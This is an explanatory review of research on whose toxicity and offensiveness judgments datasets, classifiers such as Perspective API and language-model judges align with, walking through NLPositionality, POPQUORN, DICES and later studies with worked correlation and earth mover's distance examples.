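# Whose toxicity judgments datasets and language models align with

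## How toxicity labels are made and what it means to align with a group

In research on online speech, a text is toxic if readers find it hateful, abusive or offensive. Platforms and publishers use software to detect toxic comments, some AI companies have used such software to clean the text they train language models on, and social scientists use it to count abuse across millions of posts. The software learns what counts as toxic from people's judgments, which differ partly by country, race, age, education and belief, so it matters whose judgments it learns from. Researchers have therefore begun to compare toxicity datasets, and the classifiers and language models that now do much of the judging, with the ratings that different groups of people give to the same texts.

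### From a post to a label

One of the early large datasets came from Wikipedia. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, took more than 100,000 comments from the pages where editors discuss articles and asked crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) whether each one was a personal attack. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on those labels and used it to label another 63 million comments.

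In a project like this, several raters judge each comment, and researchers combine their answers. If six out of ten raters call a comment an attack, a majority vote labels it an attack, while keeping the share gives it a label of 0.6. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017), which reuses the Wikipedia comments, describes both kinds of label. When raters answer on a scale, researchers often take the mean. Each method produces an aggregated label, one value per text, and training adjusts the classifier to match that value as often as possible. Cambo and Gergle (2022) point out in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* that with majority voting, even the slightest majority becomes the truth that the program learns.

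Wulczyn and colleagues judged their classifier to be about as good as three crowd workers combined. That is a respectable score, but it only measures how well the classifier can substitute for more workers of the same kind, not whether those workers resemble the people who will read the comments.

Before and after the raters vote, someone also has to pick the texts, word the question, choose the learning algorithm and decide which errors are tolerable. Some texts are written for the dataset rather than taken from the web. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) reports that 20 trained annotators wrote about 40,000 entries for the Dynahate dataset over four rounds, with a model in the loop. Little is known about the raters behind most datasets. A review by Vidgen and Derczynski, cited in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), found detailed information about the raters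 for only 12 of 63 datasets of offensive language.

Raters can disagree for reasons other than a difference of perspective. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces disagreement to the text (ambiguity, missing context), the task (vague instructions, a finer rating scale) and the raters, who differ in values and group memberships but also get tired and click carelessly. Abercrombie and colleagues, whom Xu and Jurgens cite, found that raters gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. To show a difference of perspective, a gap between two groups has to be larger than such inconsistency alone would produce.

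### Toxic, offensive and hateful

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, use "toxic" as an umbrella term for text that contains hate speech, is abusive or gives offence. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the best-known toxicity classifier, has a narrower public definition: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw's instructions let raters mark a comment toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone, although the public definition requires both.

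Offensive language is anything that upsets or insults, including swearing. Abusive language overlaps with it heavily, though *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes that abuse more strongly suggests intent. Hate speech needs a particular kind of target. *AfriHate* (2025) gives language models a typical definition: public speech that expresses hate or encourages violence towards a person or group because of race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or a similar characteristic. Swearing about a jar that won't open is therefore offensive at most, because it has no such target. Hate speech also doesn't have to contain rude words, so a calm statement that members of some religion should be driven out of town still qualifies.

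Definitions vary even for a single term. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) finds large variation in what datasets mean by hate speech. *Define Your Terms* (2024) compares several definitions, including one that counts a post as offensive if *anyone* could consider it so. A rater following that definition has to guess how other people might feel rather than report their own feelings.

The studies of group differences also ask raters different questions. Pei and Jurgens asked how offensive a comment was; Sap and colleagues asked how offensive and how racist; Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked whether a text was hate speech. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, pooled three datasets on offensiveness with two on hate speech, reasoning that people perceive the two similarly and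 that hate speech is a subset of offensive language. That seems a fair working assumption, but when two studies disagree about which group a model matches best, it makes sense to check whether they asked different questions.

### The judges

Researchers compare people's toxicity ratings with a dataset's existing aggregated labels and with the outputs of dedicated classifiers and general language models.

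Perspective API, which Jigsaw has offered free of charge since 2017, is the dedicated classifier that researchers have tested most. A user sends it a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. As of early December 2026, the service is in its last weeks. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the end date.

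Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, so a score expresses the program's confidence under an even split that no real website has. A score of 0.8 does not mean that eight readers in ten would object, or that the comment is twice as bad as one at 0.4. Users choose their own cut-off, such as 0.7, and often don't report it. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues discuss work by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored one popular benchmark with a later version and found that the number of prompts counted as toxic fell by about half. Any figure for how well Perspective matches a group therefore applies to only one version, and nobody will be able to repeat the comparison after the shutdown. As a partial remedy, Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets.

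The open classifier Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service uses a fixed list of categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy as part of their input, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity.

A language model judge is a general language model that rates texts in place of human raters. The researcher gives it the question and answer options that people saw, and records its verdict in one of two ways. Alipour and colleagues had the model name an option and justify it. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, instead took the probability that the model assigned to each of five answer letters, which gives a spread of opinion from a single question. They tested both base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruct models, which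 were trained further to follow instructions. They also tried demographic prompting, telling the model to judge as a person of a stated gender, race, age or education.

### Positionality, and how to measure it

A person's positionality is the social standpoint from which they judge. It includes their background, identity and experience, and the views these have given them. Santy and colleagues give the example of a US-born researcher who naturally starts from American English when building a toxicity detector, so the detector misses "presstitute", an insult in Indian politics.

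Cambo and Gergle applied the term to software, defining model positionality as "the social and cultural position of a model with regard to the stakeholders" around it, meaning the people who build it, the raters who label its data and the users who depend on it. Santy and colleagues extended the idea to datasets. In practice, the positionality of a model or dataset means which groups' judgments it matches best. The usual suspicion is that those groups are WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), an acronym for the populations that research over-represents.

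To measure the match, or group alignment, Santy and colleagues asked people who stated their backgrounds to rate existing texts. They averaged each text's ratings within a group, such as college-educated raters. They then correlated each group's averages with the dataset's labels or a model's outputs and ranked the groups by correlation.

The correlation is Pearson's r, which compares how far each score falls above or below the average of its own set. It is 1 if the two sets deviate from their averages in the same direction and in constant proportion, −1 if they deviate in opposite directions and in constant proportion, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Because each set is measured from its own average, r works even when a classifier's scores run from 0 to 1 and the raters' votes from −1 to 1. For the same reason, r does not reflect whether one set's scores are higher overall than the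 other's. Five invented posts, rated from 1 to 5 and counted as toxic at 3 or above, illustrate how much disagreement this can conceal.

| Invented post | Group A | Group B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Toxic posts | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| r with the model | 1.00 | 0.45 | |

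The model's score is always half of Group A's rating plus 0.5, so the two are perfectly correlated. Yet Group A rates four posts as toxic and the model rates only one as toxic. Group B has the same mean rating as the model and the same number of toxic posts, and its ratings are closer to the model's (0.5 points away on average, against 1.25 for Group A). But it orders the posts differently, so its r is only 0.45. A study that ranks groups by correlation would therefore report that the model aligns with Group A, even though moderation based on the model's scores would leave up three posts that Group A considers toxic. Individual raters also differ in how offensive they find the same texts, a tendency known as rater sensitivity, and r doesn't reflect this tendency when a whole group shares it.

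Averages can also hide differences between groups. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a 1–5 scale. The men gave 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups average 2.5. The paper measures the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is based on how many steps along the scale the ratings in one set must move to match the other set. The distance here is one step per rating on average, because two of the women's ratings move up by one, one moves down by two, and one stays the same.

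Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree with one another. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The Wikipedia raters reached 0.45 on a sample of comments. Alpha matters for alignment because a group whose members hardly agree has no common judgment for a model to match. Cambo and Gergle raise this objection to sorting raters by demographic traits at all.

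### Two datasets that later studies reuse

Pei and Jurgens built POPQUORN, a collection covering four language tasks, to study how raters' backgrounds affect their answers. For the offensiveness task, they used Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to recruit 262 people in the United States who matched the country's population in sex, age and race. Each person saw 50 Reddit comments and rated the offensiveness of each one on a five-point scale, where 1 meant that it wasn't offensive at all and 5 that it was very offensive. This produced 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments, or 8.7 per comment. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.29, partly because Pei and Jurgens deliberately included many borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most.

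The comments came from an older dataset, Ruddit, whose raters had used best–worst scaling, picking the most and least offensive comments out of small sets. That method only ranks the comments, while POPQUORN's ratings also measure how offensive raters found each one, which makes them more useful for the problem in the table above. Averaged over all raters, the new ratings correlate with the old scores at 0.67. POPQUORN's weakness is the number of ratings per comment, which is high for the field but falls quickly when a researcher splits the ratings by race or age. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) used only three ratings per text, drawn at random, so that every text had the same number.

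*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses few texts and many raters. DICES-350 consists of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. All 123 raters, who were in the United States, judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The team later dropped 19 of them for careless work, which left 104, including 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino and 21 Asian raters. Every conversation therefore has more than 20 judgments from each of these groups, which POPQUORN's texts do not.

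DICES raters judged safety, which is broader than toxicity. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches, and a single "yes" made the conversation count as unsafe for that rater. A conversation in which a chatbot politely endorses a brand can therefore be labeled unsafe. Conclusions about toxicity that rest on DICES need that caveat. Its answers (safe, unsafe or unsure) also don't map neatly onto a five-point scale, which is partly why Occhipinti and colleagues left DICES out of their comparison.

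### Where the researchers part

Santy and colleagues argue that datasets and models align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people, and Occhipinti and colleagues report that language model judges similarly default to White and college-educated raters. Alipour and colleagues counter that demographic identity explains little of the agreement between models and people, and that the difficulty of the text, the rater's sensitivity and the group's internal agreement explain more. Sap and colleagues look beyond identity to what raters believe about racism, free speech and the harm words do. The dispute is about whether the gaps between groups would remain if each group had the same number of raters, whether "Western" means anything here beyond "English-speaking", and whether the skew comes from the raters, the texts or the later training of the models. It is also about whose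 judgment a system should follow when the groups disagree, which correlations cannot settle.

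## NLPositionality: the worldwide comparison of raters with datasets and classifiers

The broadest evidence that toxicity datasets and models align with Western, educated and younger people comes from Santy and colleagues, who presented it in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They argue that dataset makers tend to choose familiar languages, texts and raters. When such choices make a system work better for some populations than for others, they call this a design bias. Captioning software that fails to transcribe women's speech is an example. A social bias already exists in society before a system is built, and a program that links doctors with men and nurses with women reproduces one.

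Santy and colleagues object to defaults that nobody chose deliberately or wrote down, since these can impose Western standards on the rest of the world. They don't demand that every tool work equally well for everyone, and they praise datasets that researchers built specifically for African languages. Developers rarely document their design choices in full, and companies often keep their models behind an online service, so outsiders can't inspect them. But outsiders can collect judgments from many kinds of people and check whose judgments the labels match.

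### The posts and the volunteers

The comparison required raters from more places than the usual sites for paid crowd work could supply. Most workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for instance, live in the United States or India. Santy and colleagues used LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments without pay, typically to learn something about themselves. The hate speech experiment opened in August 2022 under the title "Do you and AI agree on what is hate speech?" By late May 2023, 484 volunteers had given 5,005 ratings of 300 posts. In a companion experiment, 612 volunteers judged how acceptable everyday actions are, bringing the total to 1,096 people from 87 countries.

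The posts came from the last two rounds of Dynahate. According to *Learning from the Worst*, the writers in those rounds looked for real hateful content online, rewrote it substantially and tried to get it past a classifier. Half of the entries are copies of other entries, changed just enough to reverse the label, for example by turning an attack on an ethnic group into an attack on the local council. Even the trained writers often disagreed when they checked one another's work (alpha of 0.55 in one round and 0.52 in the other). Santy and colleagues picked these rounds because the hate in them is often implicit, which made differences between groups more likely to appear. They drew equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts and spread the hateful ones evenly over the kinds of people they target. This sample is useful for finding disagreement, but not for estimating how often the same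 groups would disagree about an ordinary comment thread.

Volunteers first stated the country they had lived in longest. The other questions about their background were optional, and only people in the United States saw the one about ethnicity, so "White" in the results means White people in the United States. The site then showed volunteers Dynahate's definition of hate speech, which requires abuse aimed at a social group, and some examples. But the instructions left out an exception in Dynahate's guidelines, which did not count abuse of men, White people or heterosexuals as hate. A volunteer who followed the instructions and rated such abuse as hateful would therefore have disagreed with the original label.

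Volunteers judged about ten posts on average, labeling each one "hate speech", "not sure" or "not hate speech". After each answer, the site showed them an AI system's verdict and the answers of other people from their country. This feedback is part of what attracts people to the site. It could also have led volunteers to answer more like their compatriots or the AI as they went along, and Santy and colleagues don't list this among the study's limitations.

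### From ratings to correlations

The analysis scores "hate speech" as 1, "not sure" as 0 and "not hate speech" as −1, then averages the scores for each post within each group. For the post "Justice for yellow man lol", the Asian, Black and Latino raters averaged 1, so all of them called it hate speech. The White raters averaged 0.33, and Santy and colleagues describe them as not sure. But they also report a variance of 1.33, which is only possible with that average if three White people rated the post, two choosing "hate speech" and one "not hate speech". The group's result therefore came from three people who disagreed, none of whom was unsure. Santy and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that averaging can make disagreement look like uncertainty.

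The next step is to correlate each group's averages with each source of labels, across all the posts that the group rated. There are five sources:

- Dynahate's own labels, hateful or not hateful.
- Perspective API's toxicity scores.
- Rewire, a commercial hate speech classifier from a London startup, which also gives a score.
- HateRoBERTa, a research classifier from a 2022 paper by Hartvigsen and colleagues, which gives a score too.
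- GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model, which answered a question about each post without seeing any examples first.

The last step is a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance results. The study has 49 groups, and with that many correlations, a few will probably look significant by luck. The correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, in this case 0.001 divided by 49, or about 0.00002. If a group's ratings had no relation to the labels, a correlation that passes this threshold would be extremely unlikely.

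That shows only that a group's ratings are related to the labels, which is expected when everyone is judging the same posts for hatefulness. It doesn't show that one group's correlation is higher than another's. Santy and colleagues rank the groups without testing the differences between them, so adjacent groups may well be tied.

Copies of the paper's main table also differ in which correlations they mark as significant, especially for GPT-4, so it is safer to rely on the p-values in the appendix. Those p-values agree with the paper's text, which treats GPT-4's correlations with the main groups as significant. The correlation of 0.75 between GPT-4 and people living in the Baltic countries, the highest for any country group, isn't significant because it comes from only 14 ratings.

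### Whose ratings the labels match

The table gives the correlations for every country, education, ethnicity, age and native-language group with at least 100 ratings. The country groups follow the World Values Survey, which clusters countries by the values people hold. Some are very broad. "African-Islamic" includes Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey, and "West and South Asia" includes India, Israel and Vietnam. "Confucian" covers China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

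| Category | Group | Ratings | Dynahate | Perspective | Rewire | HateRoBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country lived in longest | English-speaking | 4,025 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| | Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| | African-Islamic | 234 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| | Catholic Europe | 183 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
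| | Confucian | 154 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| | Orthodox Europe | 139 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| | West and South Asia | 116 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Education | Before high school | 116 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| | High school | 908 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| | College | 2,383 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| | Graduate school | 604 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
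| | PhD | 359 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| | Professional school | 195 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Ethnicity (US only) | White | 1,831 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| | Asian | 644 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| | Black | 287 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| | Latino | 239 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Age | 10–20 | 1,615 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
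| | 20–30 | 2,114 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| | 30–40 | 419 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| | 40–50 | 256 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| | 50–60 | 199 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Native language | English | 3,622 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| | Other | 1,020 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The Dynahate column supports the first position best. Dynahate's labels correlate at 0.70 with the ratings of people who have lived longest in English-speaking countries, and no other country group in the table gets above 0.47. By education, ethnicity and age, the correlations are highest for people who went to college (0.66), White people (0.69) and people aged 20 to 30 (0.65). Santy and colleagues note that this is roughly the profile of the people who wrote Dynahate's examples.

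Dynahate's labels have a correlation of 0.70 with native English speakers' ratings and 0.46 with non-native speakers' ratings. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line relation with the labels accounts for about half of the variation in native speakers' ratings and about a fifth of the variation in non-native speakers' ratings. Non-native speakers gave more than 1,000 ratings, an average of over three per post, so this gap rests on more data than most of the others in the table.

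Several of these patterns also hold for the classifiers and GPT-4. College-educated people have the highest correlation among education groups in all five columns. People aged 20 to 30 lead the age groups in four columns and are 0.01 behind the leader in the Rewire column. English-speaking countries come first in every column except GPT-4's, where the Confucian countries lead 0.52 to 0.41. In the companion experiment on everyday actions, the labels of a different dataset also matched English-speaking countries (0.76), college-educated people (0.74), White people (0.73) and people in their twenties (0.74) best or nearly best. Santy and colleagues conclude that language technologies are WEIRD "to an extent, though each to varying degrees".

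All five columns in a row use the same ratings from the same volunteers, though, so they shouldn't be counted as five separate confirmations. If one group rated carelessly or gave few ratings per post, its correlations would be lower across the whole row, whatever the labels were.

### Where the headline fits badly

Agreement with the labels does not rise steadily with education or fall steadily with age, although the words "educated" and "younger" suggest that it does. The figures support only the narrower claim about college. For Dynahate, the correlation rises from 0.37 for people who left before high school to 0.66 for those who went to college, then falls to 0.59 for graduate school and 0.48 for people with a PhD. In every column, people with a PhD match the labels less well than people with only a high school education.

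The correlations vary less regularly with age. The correlation with Dynahate is 0.65 for people in their twenties, 0.48 for people in their thirties and 0.63 for people in their forties, and the same dip occurs in the other four columns. The dip probably reflects which people in their thirties volunteered and how many posts they rated, since it's hard to think of a reason why people that age would have an unusual sense of what is hateful and then lose it ten years later. But if chance can produce a gap of 0.15 between neighboring age groups, gaps of a similar size elsewhere in the table are somewhat suspect too, including the one between White and Asian raters (0.69 against 0.57).

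The claim about White raters is the weakest of the four. White raters have the highest correlation with Dynahate and Rewire, trail Asian raters by only 0.01 for HateRoBERTa and GPT-4, and rank lowest of all the ethnic groups for Perspective. Santy and colleagues report the Perspective result as unexpected and don't explain it. They also write that Black, Latino and Native American people rank lowest in alignment, but Latino raters have the highest correlation with Perspective of the four groups in the table. Even for Dynahate, Black raters (0.56) are practically level with Asian raters (0.57).

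Perspective matched every group rather poorly, and these results don't mean that it favors Latino readers. A correlation of 0.34 across 300 posts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.44, which contains three quarters of the values in the Perspective column.

The statement that people with professional degrees rank lowest among the education groups is also only partly right. It is true of the three classifiers and GPT-4, but this group has the second-highest correlation with Dynahate (0.61). Low agreement among its members (alpha was 0.09) may explain its poor match with the classifiers and GPT-4. "Western" may not be the right word either, given the low figures for continental Europe.

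Non-binary people have a lower correlation than both men and women in all five columns. This result is not among the headline findings, although it is more consistent than most of them. For Dynahate, the correlation is 0.57 for non-binary people, 0.65 for men and 0.63 for women. For Rewire, it is 0.37, 0.56 and 0.53, respectively. Disagreement among non-binary raters doesn't seem to be the cause, because they agreed with one another more (alpha 0.48) than men (0.37) or women (0.39) did. But they gave only 329 ratings, compared with 1,798 from men and 2,357 from women, so the gap still needs a correction for group size.

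### Five sources that answered different questions

The differences between columns are larger than most of the differences within them. English-speaking raters, for example, correlate at 0.70 with Dynahate but 0.33 with Perspective. The sources weren't all measuring the same thing, so this gap doesn't show that Perspective is less Western than Dynahate.

The volunteers judged whether posts were hate speech, whereas Perspective scores rudeness and disrespect in general. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a tool designed to measure toxicity can't be used to measure hate speech without separate validation. They also cite research finding that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, the kind of hate these 300 posts were chosen for. *Learning from the Worst* cites results from HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate speech detection, on which Perspective classified 90% of the hateful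 cases correctly but only 48% of the non-hateful ones. Half of the volunteers' posts were non-hateful, and false alarms on those would have lowered Perspective's correlation with every group.

The remaining differences between groups in the Perspective column would be hard to explain even if they were larger. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, so an outsider can measure whether the service matches one group better than another, but can't tell whether a difference comes from the raters, their instructions or the texts they saw.

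Santy and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each post contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language", while the volunteers judged whether it was hate speech. For a post that curses a broken phone, the correct answer to GPT-4's question is yes, but a volunteer following the instructions would mark the post as not hate speech. GPT-4 also gave a category instead of a score, so its answers couldn't show that one post was a closer call than another. Its correlations were modest, around 0.4 for most of the larger groups, partly because of the question, and they probably understate how well it could have matched anyone.

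Rewire matches most groups better than Perspective does, but it has close ties to Dynahate. According to the online safety company ActiveFence (2023), Rewire's co-founder and chief executive is Bertie Vidgen, the lead author of the Dynahate paper. ActiveFence also says that Rewire repeatedly generates texts that challenge a model and retrains the model on them, which is how Dynahate was made. Rewire's ranking of groups resembles Dynahate's, with English-speaking, college-educated and White raters leading in both, but this may reflect a shared approach to hate speech more than a general tendency of classifiers. HateRoBERTa, which has no such tie to Dynahate's makers, aligns almost equally with all the ethnic groups, with scores from 0.31 to 0.33.

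### Limits of the sample and the method

Santy and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. Their volunteers needed internet access and chose to take part, so they don't represent the world's population, or even their own countries. All the posts were in English. Someone in Vietnam or Nigeria who takes an English-language quiz about AI and hate speech has probably seen more English-language internet culture than most people there. If so, the gaps between countries could be larger in the general population than among these volunteers.

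Despite its reach, the sample was young and mostly from English-speaking countries. People who had lived longer in those countries than anywhere else gave 80% of the ratings, and people under 30 gave about three quarters. Ratings from people living in West and South Asia have a correlation of 0.77 with Dynahate, the highest in that column, but there are only 21 of them. Among people who had lived in the region longer than anywhere else, who gave 116 ratings, the correlation is 0.34. The paper warns that results from small groups may not generalize and that relying on a few people to represent a marginalized community risks tokenizing them.

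NLPositionality also acknowledges as a limitation that it analyzes one trait at a time. A White American college student in her twenties counts in the rows for native English speakers, White people, college education and ages 20 to 30. Because so many volunteers were probably like her, the four traits in the headline finding could partly reflect the same people counted four times. The published correlations can't show whether going to college makes any difference among people with the same native language, or whether White and Black graduates of the same age would still differ. Answering those questions would require analyzing individual ratings with several traits considered together.

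Santy and colleagues use demographics as a stand-in for a person's standpoint, but they concede that it is reductionist to assume that everyone in a demographic group thinks alike. They suggest that a person's attitudes or beliefs may be a more reliable guide. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline. It found that labels matched the average ratings of some groups better than others, but it didn't show that membership in those groups is the reason.

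### The systems since 2023

The systems in the table are now out of date. ActiveFence announced that it had bought Rewire in March 2023, four months before the study was presented. Jigsaw is about to switch off Perspective, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Anyone can still compare the Dynahate labels with new raters' judgments, though, because the labels in a published dataset stay the same.

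In 2024, Alipour and colleagues reused the volunteers' ratings to test two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and this time gave the models the same question that the volunteers had answered. GPT-4o mini's correlations were 0.66 with White raters, 0.65 with Asian raters, 0.59 with Hispanic raters and 0.41 with Black raters. Gemini's were lower but in the same order (0.62, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.35). GPT-4's original correlations with these groups were all between 0.31 and 0.39.

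Because both the model and the question changed, their contributions to the rise can't be separated. GPT-4's correlations with White and Black raters were nearly equal, at 0.38 and 0.37. With GPT-4o mini, the correlation rose by 0.28 for White raters but by only 0.04 for Black raters. The mismatched question may therefore have hidden a racial gap in the original study, although Black volunteers gave less than a sixth as many ratings as White volunteers.

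Those two models are also old now, and studies of more recent ones mostly have to rely on other ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues, for instance, took their offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, whose raters all lived in the United States. Its ratings allow comparisons by race, age, gender and education, but not by country.

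## Whose offensiveness ratings language models reproduce by default

Researchers who need offensiveness ratings for thousands of comments now often ask a language model instead of hiring people, and they rarely tell it whose view to take. If the model's ratings are closer to one group's than to another's, anyone who treats it as a neutral rater unintentionally favors that group. The results of Santy and colleagues suggest that the default ratings will be closest to those of White, college-educated and young people.

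Occhipinti and colleagues looked for such a default in 23 open-weight models from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3), with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models judged the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails, both from POPQUORN, and the intimacy of tweets from another dataset. The study compared these judgments with 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people, of whom 251 rated the Reddit comments.

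The team left out groups with too few raters, including Latino and non-binary people and people who hadn't finished high school. So when the team reports that a model is closest to White raters, it is comparing them only with Black and Asian raters.

### Scoring a spread of answers

The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five points on the rating scale with the share of a group's raters who chose each point. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities and the raters' shares for the Reddit comment introduced earlier, which swears about laws on what women may do with their bodies.

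| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) | Mean, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

The last column shows averages on a scale where the five points are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so both groups' average of 2.5 becomes 0.375.

To calculate the earth mover's distance between the model and a group, add up the model's probabilities from left to right, do the same for the group's shares, and sum the gaps between the two running totals:

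EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

For example, P₂ is the total probability the model gives to the first two answers, and Q₂ is the share of the group that chose either of them. The fifth running total is always 1 for both, so it adds nothing to the distance. The largest possible distance is 4, when the model puts all its probability on one end of the scale and everyone in the group chose the other. The score is 1 − EMD/4, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for opposite extremes.

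For the men, the gaps are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which add up to 0.97 and give a score of 0.76. For the women, the gaps are 0.50, 0.43, 0.28 and 0.24, which add up to 1.45 and give a score of 0.64. The model is closer to the men on this comment because it favors the upper middle of the scale, while half of the women chose the lowest point.

The score doesn't indicate whether a model rated a comment as more or less offensive than a group did. Llama rated this comment as more offensive than the average man or woman did, but a model that rated it as less offensive by the same amount could have scored just as low. A low score for a group therefore doesn't mean that the model overlooks things the group finds offensive.

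### What the 23 models match best

Averaged over the three tasks, all 11 base models and most of the 12 instruct models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruct models. Since one step on the five-point scale equals 0.25, a base model would need about 36 more one-step changes per 100 ratings to match Black raters than to match White raters. An instruct model would need about 19 more.

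The larger figure is misleading, though. Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five answers, which resembles the ratings of a large group that disagrees. On many texts, the Black or Asian group had only one rater, and a single rating has no spread. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. The instruct models' racial gaps also shrank but kept their direction in every model. Since people mostly use instruct models as judges, the direction of their racial gaps is better evidence for a White default than the 0.089.

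The default is also weaker for offensiveness than the averages over three tasks suggest. On the Reddit comments alone, the instruct models' gap between White and Black raters was 0.023, equivalent to shifting about 9 in 100 ratings by one step, and three of the 12 models weren't closer to White raters than to Black raters.

The education results differ by task. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruct models were closest to raters with a high school education or less. All 12 were closest to college-educated raters on politeness, which is the main reason they were also closest to that group when the tasks were pooled. The paper's abstract reports the pooled result, which held for every model, as a general finding. But the study is not evidence that the chat models people use share college graduates' idea of what is toxic.

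Gender made almost no difference, with average gaps below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters (60 to 69) and most instruct models to the youngest (18 to 24), so later training may change whose judgments a model resembles. The instruct models' closest age group also varied by task, so they have no stable age default.

Model size had a clearer effect than any of these traits. Among the instruct models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.85. A larger model is therefore likely to be a better judge on average, but users can't infer from this whether it treats the groups more evenly.

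### GPT-4o and Claude against individual raters

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, by Schäfer and colleagues, tests OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude, commercial models of the kind most people use over small open-weight ones when they can. It uses 4,500 ratings of the same 1,500 Reddit comments. One version of the prompt only asked for a rating, and another also told the model that it was a person of any gender, race, age, occupation and education. The two versions gave similar results, and the published figures average over them.

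The distance between the model and a person is the number of points between their ratings of the same comment. A regression estimates how much each trait adds to this distance while holding the other traits constant. It also accounts for comments that are hard for everybody and raters who are unusual in general. Santy and colleagues correlated one trait at a time, so they could not separate the traits' effects.

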